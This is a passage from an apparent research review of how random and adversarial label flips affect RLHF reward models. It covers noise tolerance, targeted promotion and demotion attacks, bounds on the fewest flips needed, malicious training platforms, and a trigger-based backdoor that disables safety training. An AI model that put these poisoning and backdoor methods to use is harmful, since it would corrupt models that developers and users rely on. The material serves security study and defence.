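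The two clusters also have to point in different enough directions, training has to stop after a limited number of steps, and the flips have to be independent of the content. For loosely clustered data, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(g²(1 − 2e)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This number depends on the flip rate in the same way as in the voting argument above. The expected error rises almost linearly towards one half as the flip rate approaches 50%.

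Im and Li expect the theorem to hold when every example has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of e. That seems reasonable in their setting, where all the examples help place a single boundary between two clusters. A chatbot has to learn many distinctions, so a low average flip rate wouldn't prevent errors on the tax questions in the earlier example.

The theory was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that a model with a particular trait would or wouldn't make. HH-RLHF was avoided because it already contains an estimated 25% to 30% noise. The model's internal representations separated the two groups of statements much better for one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades, than for another, a desire to remove safety precautions. As more labels were flipped, accuracy on the first trait stayed high for longer, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost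 linearly.

How well the statements separate also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated them better than the base version and was more robust to label noise. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worse on both counts. This may partly explain why an 8-billion-parameter reward model did fairly well with a fifth of its labels reversed. But sorting statements by trait is simpler than comparing two long answers, and Im and Li didn't study reinforcement learning.

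### Simulated robots

Noise has done much more damage in control tasks, where an agent learns to walk or move objects from comparisons of short clips. The agent acts for a while, a teacher compares some of the clips, the reward model trains on the new labels, and the agent then trains against the updated reward model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced the human teacher with programs that know the true reward. One always answers correctly, and four others each depart from it in a single way:

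- The mistaken teacher reverses its answer 10% of the time.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. A step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer when both clips have a low reward.
- The undecided teacher declares a tie when the two rewards are close.

Another teacher chooses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without labels, so that the teacher sees varied behaviour. It also rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes.

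Both algorithms did fairly well with the correct, skipping and undecided teachers, but often poorly with the mistaken and random ones. On the four-legged walking task, a teacher that skipped or declared ties was more useful than one that always gave the right answer. If people resemble these teachers, a labelling form that lets them decline to choose should do less harm than one that makes them guess.

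*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for higher error rates. The method RIME is a modification of PEBBLE designed to tolerate wrong labels. Scores are total true reward for the walking tasks and the percentage of successful attempts for the other two.

| Task | PEBBLE, correct labels | PEBBLE, 30% flipped | RIME, correct labels | RIME, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 431 | 959 | 741 |
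| Four-legged walking | 620 | 125 | 678 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 22% | 100% | 80% |
| Hammering | 37% | 9% | 56% | 59% |

At a 30% flip rate, PEBBLE lost half to four fifths of its performance, even though Cheng and colleagues allowed the noisier runs twice as many labels on the first three tasks and four times as many on hammering. RIME seemed to do slightly better at hammering with noise than without it, possibly because of the extra labels, but results on that task varied so widely between runs that the difference means little. A myopic teacher did much less harm. PEBBLE's score on two-legged walking fell from 877 to 763, and its scores on the other three tasks stayed level or rose.

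T5-Large lost little at flip rates that badly damaged these agents. One likely reason is that the two-legged walker had only 500 to 1,000 labels. Another is that a language model has already been pretrained on text, whereas PEBBLE's reward model starts from scratch. Mistakes can also compound in control tasks. If the reward model is wrong early on, the agent practises the wrong behaviour, and the teacher then sees less informative clips.

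### How RIME filters labels

RIME relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label that sharply contradicts the reward model is therefore more likely than others to be wrong. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, RIME also trains the reward model to predict the reward that the agent receives for reaching unfamiliar states. This gives the reward model a sensible starting point when the first labels arrive, and the agent loses less of what it learned while exploring.

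Each time the reward model trains on labels, RIME calculates every label's loss, −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the recorded winner. It then compares the loss with two thresholds. The lower one comes from a short argument. If the loss on correct labels is at most ρ, the reward model gives each correct winner a probability of at least e^(−ρ). If someone flips such a label, the recorded winner's probability is at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so the loss must be at least

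−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If the largest loss on a correct label, ρ, is 0.1, a flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it trusted in the previous update. It then raises the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, because correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour can also have high losses. The multiple falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter gradually becomes stricter.

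RIME keeps labels whose loss is below this threshold. It reverses labels whose loss is above about 6.9, meaning the reward model assigned the recorded winner a probability below 1 in 1,000. It leaves labels in between out of that update. The reward model then trains on the kept and reversed labels, and the process repeats with the next batch.

A filter like this can fail if the reward model starts out wrong, because it will discard correct labels and reinforce the model's mistakes. Tests of the method's separate parts suggest that this risk is real when labels are scarce. On a two-legged walking task with 30% of labels flipped, PEBBLE scored 431 on its own, 457 with the filter, 483 with the warm start, and 741 with both. On a button-pressing task with 20 times as many labels, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%.

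A simpler method, which drops a preset share of the labels, starting with those that have the highest loss, did nearly as well as RIME on four-legged walking and button pressing but clearly worse on the other two tasks. Label smoothing, a common change to the training target, barely helped.

RIME still needs more labels as the noise increases. With a fixed number of labels, its score on two-legged walking fell from 909 at a 10% flip rate to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised the score to 741, which recovered most of the loss between 20% and 30%. This fits the voting rule, which predicts that a 30% flip rate needs about 2.25 times as many labels as 20%. On a button-pressing task, the same doubling raised the success rate from 39% to 80%, compared with 92% at a 20% flip rate.

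Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on labels from people. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot, knowing only that it was supposed to do backflips. They gave 100 labels in total, and nearly 40% of these contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. Trained on these labels with RIME, the robot learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than with PEBBLE.

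This is a small trial on a single task, and the 40% may overstate how often the students were wrong, because some disagreements could be reasonable opinions about what a good backflip looks like. By the voting rule, 100 labels with 40% flipped uniformly at random would be worth only about four correct ones, which is very little to learn a backflip from. The students' errors were probably concentrated instead on clips of similar quality, where a wrong answer does less harm.

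## Who could corrupt the labels on purpose, and what would they control?

A reward model can tolerate many random errors because they are spread about evenly across subjects, so right labels still outnumber wrong ones on each subject. An attacker can instead put all the errors on the one subject where they want the model to change.

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 pairs, 250 of them about a particular vaccine, and an attacker flips 200 labels, or 0.5% of the total. Judges prefer the better answer with probability 0.9. If the flips fell at random, they would change only about one of the 250 vaccine labels. The formula for random flips, p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p, then gives 0.896, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 2.15. But if all 200 flips fall on the vaccine pairs, the flip rate there is 80%, and

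p′ = 0.8 + (1 − 1.6) × 0.9 = 0.26.

The fitted gap is now −1.05, so the reward model prefers the worse answer.

This assumes the attacker picks among the 250 pairs without looking at the labels, so some flips correct annotators' mistakes. An attacker who reads the labels first would flip only those that favour the better answer, which lowers p′ to 0.10. This attacker needs 100 flips (0.25% of the dataset) to produce a tie.

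Checks on overall accuracy would barely show the change. The vaccine pairs make up 0.6% of the data, so a reward model that ranked all of them wrongly would lose at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on a test set with the same mix of subjects.

The example treats the vaccine pairs as separate from everything else. In a real reward model the same weights score every answer, so the other 39,750 labels might partly undo the damage, or the false preference might spread to neighbouring subjects. There is a precedent in simpler models, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls "subpopulation poisoning". An attacker flips labels in one group of examples, and the model then makes mistakes across the whole group. The attacker must flip more labels when the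 group is larger.

### What an attacker might want

The crudest goal is to make the model worse at everything. Flipping labels is an inefficient way to do this, since T5-Large lost little performance until about 30% of its labels were wrong. Vassilev and colleagues also note that standard performance checks usually detect such attacks. An attacker who can change only a few labels therefore has good reason to choose a narrower goal.

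One narrower goal is to promote or demote a target, such as a product, a political claim or a type of answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, define promotion as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a set C of target answers and a corruption budget of B labels, and chooses which labels to flip in order to maximise

Σ P(r(c) ≥ r(x)), summed over every target c in C,

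where r is the reward model trained on the corrupted labels and x is a randomly drawn competitor. The attacker doesn't know what the targets will compete with in future, so they use answers already in the dataset as a sample. Demotion minimises the same sum. A company might want to demote a rival's product, for example, or someone might want a chatbot to stop mentioning vaccines when people ask about an infectious disease.

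An attacker may also want to plant a backdoor. This usually requires putting a trigger into some of the training text as well as corrupting the labels. To activate the backdoor, someone then has to enter the trigger once the model is in use.

The attacker may also want the model to state an invented fact to everyone who asks. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that a single user could do this with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes.

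### Who has access to what

How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of the training process they can reach.

| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Labels on assigned pairs, sometimes the prompts | Those pairs and the labelling instructions | Revenge for a grievance, or payment for promoting something |
| Someone who edits a stored dataset | Any label, and possibly prompts and answers | The whole dataset, perhaps the model too | Promotion, demotion or a backdoor |
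| Publisher of an open dataset | Prompts, answers and labels | The whole dataset, but not who will use it or how | A backdoor or bias in many models |
| End user | Their own prompts and ratings | Only the model's visible answers | False knowledge or promotion |
| Provider of training software | Training code, and through it all the data | The customer's data, model and settings | To undermine particular customers' aims |

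The last column is informed guesswork, since there is no survey of real attackers.

Wu and colleagues describe several ways to get false labels into a dataset. Attackers could sign up as annotators on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, join an outsourcing firm, bribe existing annotators, create fake accounts, or install malware that submits answers from other people's devices. The corruption budget B represents a practical limit, such as the number of accounts an attacker can create or the money available for bribes.

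Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the reward model's architecture and the entire dataset. A black-box attacker may not know the architecture, or may be able to see and change only part of the data. A malicious annotator is nearly always a black-box attacker, while someone who edits a stored dataset can read all of it before choosing which labels to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who edits the dataset but can only flip labels, not add new pairs.

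*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an annotator who controls only the labels arguably the most realistic attacker. Such an attacker would struggle to carry out the vaccine attack alone. Suppose 40 annotators, the number who worked on InstructGPT, share the 40,000 pairs at random. Each sees about six of the 250 vaccine pairs, so an annotator who always picks the worse answer lowers p only from 0.9 to about 0.88. About 18 of the 40 would have to do this to reverse the preference.

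An annotator who also writes the prompts, as in the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr used, has a much easier task. One person could add 200 vaccine pairs with false labels to the 250 honest ones and produce a tie, with 225 votes on each side. Those 200 pairs would be a fifth of the annotator's 1,000, so a developer who counted each annotator's pairs by subject might notice. Specialist subjects may also be at greater risk, because a few experts could end up labelling most of the pairs.

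### How official taxonomies classify these attacks

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. General degradation is an "availability" attack, which makes a system less usable. Promotion, demotion and false knowledge would fit under "integrity" attacks, which make the system produce what the attacker wants. A backdoor that removes a chatbot's safeguards could also count as "misuse enablement". The index has no separate entry for preference labels, so flipping them falls under data poisoning. But Vassilev and colleagues name RLHF as a possible target, because developers may deliberately collect its data from a large number of people.

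Much of the research that the taxonomy covers concerns "clean-label" poisoning, in which attackers can change the training examples but not their labels. In a label-flip attack on preferences, the attacker changes the labels but not the prompts or answers, so defences that look for strange or altered text cannot detect it.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and several of its entries match rows of the table. The supply-chain entry *Data* covers an attacker who changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces for a private dataset. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers an attacker who releases either a new poisoned dataset or a corrupted copy of an existing one. Neither definition includes how often attackers use the technique.

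### A malicious training platform

Many developers train models with software that someone else wrote. TRL, an open-source library for RLHF, had over 8 million downloads by January 2025. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tested what could happen if such software were malicious.

In one attack, a platform that trains reward models for customers uses a hidden classifier to search their preference data for pairs about a subject the attacker cares about. If it finds any, the platform swaps the winner and loser in some or all of them before training the reward model. Customers working on other subjects get normal results, which makes the platform harder to distinguish from an honest one. The targeted customer's own copy of the data could also remain intact, so inspecting it would not reveal the swaps.

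The simulated customer wanted a language model to produce less hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, including 1,548 that their classifier had identified as containing hate speech, and flipped between a quarter and all of the labels on those 1,548 pairs. They then trained two small reward models, based on DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured how often each agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF's test set.

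| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Labels flipped | Share of all pairs | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 387 | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 774 | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 1,161 | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| All | 1,548 | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

With every targeted label flipped, accuracy on the whole test set fell by 6.7 points for DistilBERT and 3.3 points for GPT-2. These figures don't show whether the reward models had reversed their preferences on hate speech in particular, so Entezami and Naseh also scored 1,284 samples related to hate speech. The corrupted reward models generally gave these samples higher scores than the clean models did, and Entezami and Naseh infer that the corrupted models would encourage such text.

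That inference is weak because only the gaps between scores matter. One model can score everything higher than another and still rank every pair the same way. A better test would compare the scores of a hateful and a harmless answer to the same prompt.

Their test of the finished language models avoids this problem by scoring all outputs with the same clean reward model. They trained three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, using PPO on about 30,000 prompts, most of them chosen because they were toxic. Models trained against corrupted reward models tended to get lower scores, and the scores shifted noticeably even when only a quarter of the targeted labels were flipped. The pattern wasn't consistent, however, as the largest model's scores moved towards zero instead of simply falling.

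The results suggest that the attack can change what a policy learns, but they don't show how much more hate speech the policy would produce. Entezami and Naseh report the policy results as plots of reward scores, and the clean reward model that produced those scores was right only about two thirds of the time. They acknowledge that human evaluation would be more reliable and that all their models were small. They compared the attack only with clean training, so it's unclear how much worse it was than the same number of random label flips.

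The attack also used far more flips than the vaccine example, between 6% and 25% of the dataset. Someone who controls the training code can flip that many labels, but they could also skip the labels and replace the finished reward model. Such an attack seems more plausible on a platform that runs on the provider's own servers, since a hidden hate-speech classifier would be easy to notice in widely read open-source code. Entezami and Naseh argue that even open-source tools are too complex for many users to check.

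### Has anyone done it?

No confirmed attack on a deployed model through its preference labels appears to be on public record. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. They list three real cases:

- In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
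- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
- Attackers submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, which led it to misclassify that ransomware family.

All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders supplied, though none of these cases involved preference labels. If a developer regularly retrains a chatbot on user ratings, outsiders could manipulate it in a similar way. The contractor who told 404 Media that they deliberately chose the worst answers described something closer to preference poisoning, but there is no evidence that those labels affected a finished model.

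The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because developers rarely publish their preference data and outsiders have little chance of finding an attack. Developers may miss one too, and Wu and colleagues argue that manual screening can't reliably tell malicious labels from unusual opinions. But an attacker who can submit false labels still has to get them past quality checks and any filtering or relabelling, and the labels must then influence a model that goes through several other stages of training. It seems quite likely that annotators have sabotaged labels on a small scale somewhere, though a successful attack on a major chatbot's preferences remains speculative.

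Public campaigns to "poison AI" mostly target the text and images that models learn from, not the comparisons between answers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to fill the web with misleading text, and artists who use the tool Nightshade to alter their images so that models learn the wrong things from them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies this type of attacker, who can publish web pages but can't control which ones a developer collects. The campaigns are evidence that some people want to damage AI models, but not that they can reach preference data.

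*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when rule-based checks provide the reward, there are no outside preference labels to corrupt, so replacing human judgements with automatic checks would remove one route for an attacker. Attackers could still poison the training data, however. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report planting backdoors in models trained with automatically verified rewards by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the program that checks the answers.

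## How few flipped labels can steer a model to a chosen target?

A label-flip attack plants no trigger, so the change in behaviour can reach everyone who uses the model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes the attacker's problem as a search for the fewest flips that bring the trained model close enough to a target. Let x be a list with one entry per label, 1 if the attacker flips it and 0 if not. The attacker tries to

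minimise the number of 1s in x, subject to ‖π(x) − π†‖₁ ≤ ε,

where π(x) is the policy trained on the altered labels, π† is the target policy and ε is the tolerance. The distance between the two policies is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each answer.

Testing every possible set of label flips is impractical, because even a dataset of 50 pairs has about a million billion such sets, and each would require training a new model. Experiments on neural networks therefore use shortcuts to choose which labels to flip, while the proofs cover simpler models in which an attacker can predict what each flip will do.

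### Promoting one answer

Wu and colleagues tested such shortcuts on reward models in three domains: language, control (simulated robots and Atari games) and product recommendation. In the main tests, the goal was to promote the single item that a clean reward model scored lowest, or to demote the single item it scored highest. These are the hardest cases.

The attacks used two families of methods to choose which labels to flip. Gradient-based methods estimate how a small change in each label would affect the target's score, then flip the labels with the most effect. This takes too much computation for large networks. Rank-by-distance methods flip labels on pairs that contain something similar to the target. The table shows the best results for promotion.

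| Setting | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety preferences, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other robots | 10% | Just over 50% |
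| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

The result for LLaMA-7B is by far the most extreme. The dataset, a version of PKU-SafeRLHF, has about 30,000 pairs, so 0.3% is roughly 90 labels. Demotion also succeeded every time at that rate, and test accuracy barely fell. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many comparisons that involve identical answers. An attacker can find and flip most of the pairs that contain the target or something very like it. As in the vaccine example, the errors are concentrated, so 0.3% of the whole dataset may be a large share of the labels relevant to the target. Wu and colleagues also ran this experiment only once because of its cost, but ran the others five times each.

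After RLHF with the corrupted reward model, the policy chose a target response 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% when 5% were flipped, compared with less than 1% without an attack. The target in this test was a random response instead of the lowest-scoring one. Making a policy choose one particular response to a prompt is a narrower goal than changing how it treats a whole subject.

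No method was best everywhere. Gradient-based methods did best at promotion on the simulated robots, especially with larger budgets, and were about equal to rank-by-distance methods on Atari. On Amazon reviews, rank-by-distance worked much better against the neural network but slightly worse against the linear model. Only rank-by-distance was practical for LLaMA-7B. These results matter for security because the simple methods need little expertise, and an annotator could follow one without knowing anything about the reward model.

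Standard defences against data poisoning made no significant difference in the LLaMA-7B test. ALIBI, the most effective defence overall, adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically. It did better on Amazon reviews, where, with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators labelled the full safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four malicious ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it. One annotator's share would be about 1.4%, more than four times the 0.3% in the LLaMA-7B attack. But if the developer assigned pairs at random, few of that annotator's pairs would contain the target.

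### Why each flip has a fixed effect

The proofs mostly concern log-linear policies. Such a policy describes each answer by a fixed list of features, ψ, and gives it a probability proportional to e^(θ·ψ), where training adjusts only the weights θ. Suppose A is the recorded winner, B the loser, and d = ψ(A) − ψ(B) the difference in their features. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights, the DPO loss for this pair is

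−log σ(m), where m = β d·(θ − θ₀).

Its gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

−(1 − σ(m)) β d.

Flipping the label changes m to −m in the loss, and the gradient becomes σ(m) β d. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

σ(m) β d + (1 − σ(m)) β d = β d.

The weights θ have dropped out, so the flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every point in training.

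For example, suppose the two features are accuracy and length, and judges compare two kinds of pair 100 times each. In the first kind, the more accurate answer is also longer, and the feature difference between it and the other answer is (0.5, 0.5). In the second kind, the more accurate answer is shorter, and the difference is (0.5, −0.5). Judges choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time in both. With β = 1 and no other penalty, training raises the accuracy weight by 2.77 and leaves the length weight unchanged.

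An attacker wants to raise the length weight by 1 without changing what the model learns about accuracy. At this target, the gradient of the loss on the honest labels is about (−1.2, 8.0). Training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the flips need to add about (1.2, −8.0). Sixteen flips come close:

| Label to flip | Shift per flip | Flips | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer, more accurate answer lost | (−0.5, −0.5) | 7 | (−3.5, −3.5) |
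| The shorter, more accurate answer won | (0.5, −0.5) | 9 | (4.5, −4.5) |
| Both | | 16 | (1.0, −8.0) |

The attack flips 16 of the 200 labels, or 8%. Retraining on the altered labels raises the accuracy weight by 2.80 and the length weight by 1.01. If two answers are equally accurate and one is 0.5 longer, the trained policy multiplies the starting odds of the longer one by about 1.65. Since the model still favours the more accurate answer in both kinds of pair, a test that only counts correct rankings would show no change.

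### Searching for the fewest flips

Because the shifts are fixed, the attacker no longer has to retrain a model for every option. Instead, the attacker must pick as few vectors as possible from a known list so that they add up to a required total. This problem is still NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* offers two approximate methods. One uses techniques for finding the nearest point in a high-dimensional grid and suits small datasets. The other is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the flip that best matches the direction of the remaining shift, up to a fixed number of flips.

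The same geometry gives a minimum number of flips. If no feature list has a length above 1, no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β. Let G be the length of the honest gradient at the target, and let ε now be the gradient error that the attacker will accept. The attacker then needs at least

(G − ε) / (2β) flips.

In the example above, G is about 8.1, so an exact attack needs at least 5 flips. This bound is loose because each flip moves the length part of the gradient by at most 0.5, so shifting that part by −8 takes 16 flips.

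A sharper test also considers the directions of the shifts. Let B be the length of the longest shift and μ the largest similarity between the directions of any two, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No attack with K flips can succeed if

(G − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1)).

Suppose G is ten times B and ε is zero. If all the shifts are perpendicular, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, but if some are parallel, the test rules out only attacks with fewer than 10. Similar pairs may therefore let an attacker succeed with fewer flips, which fits the LLaMA-7B result. Since μ depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, a single duplicate is enough to weaken the guarantee. Trim-K, a defence against label flips, also relies on the fixed shift.

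The experiments on real data were small. They used log-linear policies and pairs from SHP, with either 7 of 50 pairs flipped or 10 of 401. In the 50-pair test, both methods found exactly the flips that the researchers had chosen, and the retrained policy was about 0.012 from the target and about 0.224 from the clean policy. But the researchers created each target by choosing the flips first and calculating the policy they would produce, so they knew that a solution with few flips existed. A real attacker would start with the behaviour they wanted, and there might be no set of flips that produces it.

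An attacker who can add new pairs has more freedom, but may still need many of them. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* studies this case for both RLHF and DPO. According to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the number of added pairs needed to mislead offline RLHF grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The number of flips grows the same way in the two-feature example. Doubling every count doubles the honest gradient, so the attack takes 32 flips instead of 16. DPO also tends to keep the trained model near the starting model, which may make distant targets harder to reach.

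### Why many examples and few features make attacks cheaper

An attacker's set of label flips may work but be larger than necessary. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows how to search for a smaller set that produces the same reward model. The theory assumes a reward model that is trained on N pairs and learns only the weights of n fixed features. The labels then affect the trained model only through n totals, one per feature.

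Suppose an attack flips two labels whose winner-minus-loser feature differences are (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.4). These add up to (0.4, −0.5). If the dataset also contains a pair with that difference, flipping it alone changes both feature totals by the same amount as flipping the other two, so the attacker gets an identical trained model with one fewer flip. Many such substitutions exist when the dataset has many more pairs than features, but there may be none when it has fewer pairs than features.

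The bounds on the cost separate the useful part of an attack from the wasted part. Let δ list the attack's changes to the probability that each pair's first answer wins, and let Pδ be the part of δ that affects the n totals. P is a projection, which removes every pattern of changes that would leave the reward model as it was. If cost means the total change in probability, the cheapest equivalent attack costs at least

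(sum of the squared entries of Pδ) / (largest absolute entry of Pδ).

Its cost is at most the total absolute size of δ, which is the original cost, or of

(a δ + b Pδ) / (a + b),

whichever is smaller. Here a is the furthest that any probability would stray outside the range from 0 to 1 if the attacker used Pδ alone, and b is the closest that any of the original attack's target probabilities comes to 0 or 1. If a is zero and b is not, the attacker can discard all the waste, and the upper bound is the total size of Pδ.

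With one label per pair, every target probability is 0 or 1, so b is zero. Unless a is also zero, the upper bound then equals the original cost, so the theorem does not guarantee any reduction on the kind of dataset developers often use. In tests with synthetic data, the total size of Pδ was still a good upper bound whenever it was below the original cost. This total was about three to four times the lower bound.

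A rough calculation shows why the ratio of examples to features matters. If an attacker flips a share f of the labels at random, the projection keeps only about n/N of the squared length of δ, so the total size of Pδ is about 0.8√(n/(fN)) times that of δ. At a 10% flip rate, the projection reduces the total size once there are more than about 6.4 examples per feature, and at 50 examples per feature it reduces it to 36% of the original. In the synthetic tests, the reduction began at about five examples per feature.

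The method was also tested on language models trained with DPO. These tests started from RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that makes answers longer, with 5% of labels flipped. The last two columns below show how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Examples per feature | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, fewer flips |
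|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

The reduction in flipped labels follows the ratio of training examples to features exactly, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training examples than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips. Even the largest reduction is modest, lowering the flip rate from 5% to about 3.5%.

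On HH-RLHF the attack also became weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini, the number of flips fell by 30% but the added length halved, so the attack achieved less per flip. A comparison with RLHFPoison at the same reduced flip rate would show whether the method chose better labels to flip or just flipped fewer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the answers stayed about as long or became longer with fewer flips.

A model with more features should be harder to attack, if those features can express everything the smaller set could. The proof assumes that the features stay fixed during training. If training can also change them, the theoretical minimum number of flipped labels may be much lower, because in the worst case the attacker has to match only one total instead of n. But the target would then be only one of several reward models that fit the labels equally well, and training might produce a different one.

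### Do the results apply to large language models?

Two of these studies tested full language models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as a reward model and trained a policy against it, and the length-attack study used DPO on models with up to 13 billion parameters. These experiments show that flipping at most 5% of labels can change a real network's behaviour. Only the theory for simpler models addresses the smallest number of flips needed.

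The assumption of fixed features fits language models least well. In a neural network, flipping a label shifts the DPO gradient by β times the gradient of log(π(A)/π(B)), which changes as the weights change. An attacker can calculate this shift for the starting model, but the calculation becomes less reliable as training continues. If fine-tuning changes the network only slightly, the early calculation may be good enough. The length attack gives some support for this, since flips chosen using the model's initial features still made answers longer after full DPO training.

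On Amazon reviews, the neural network was easier to attack than the linear model, so more complex models are not necessarily harder to attack. The neural network was also slightly more accurate on clean data, 92.3% against 91.5%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the more vulnerable model.

Calculating the best flips under the theory also requires the features of every pair and all the existing labels, which an ordinary annotator wouldn't have. In the control tasks, Wu and colleagues found that success fell fairly slowly when the attacker saw only part of the data. On the simulated robots, gradient-based attacks also worked about as well without knowledge of the network's architecture. They didn't report the same tests for LLaMA-7B.

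All the proofs assume offline training, in which the developer collects all the labels once, before training. If the developer keeps collecting labels on the model's latest answers, the attacker can't plan all the flips in advance, because the later pairs don't exist yet. Honest annotators would also see the behaviour the attacker had promoted and could mark it down. But an attacker who still had access could flip some of the new labels too, so the outcome would depend on how many each side controlled.

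## Can poisoned preferences plant a hidden trigger?

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, which could be a rare string of characters, a common word or a topic. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, a backdoor is harder to spot than an attack that makes a chatbot praise a product to everyone, which users or developers would probably notice.

A rare trigger also makes it easy to concentrate false labels. In the vaccine example, the attacker had to outvote honest annotators who had labelled the same 250 pairs. If the attacker adds a string that nobody else uses, every pair containing it carries the attacker's label. But honest annotators label very similar prompts without the trigger, and the model learns the opposite preference from those labels. It therefore has to learn from the poisoned pairs that one short string reverses the judgement.

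### A trigger that turns off safety training

In 2023 Rando and Tramèr tested whether an annotator could plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request. Their attacker writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger to the end of each, and labels the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker also wants the model to stay safe when the trigger is absent, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

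Rando and Tramèr simulated this attacker on the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness subset of the Anthropic data. In randomly chosen pairs, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the winning and losing answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to imitate the winning answers, then turned these models into reward models. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer the original annotator judged safer.

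| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,126 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

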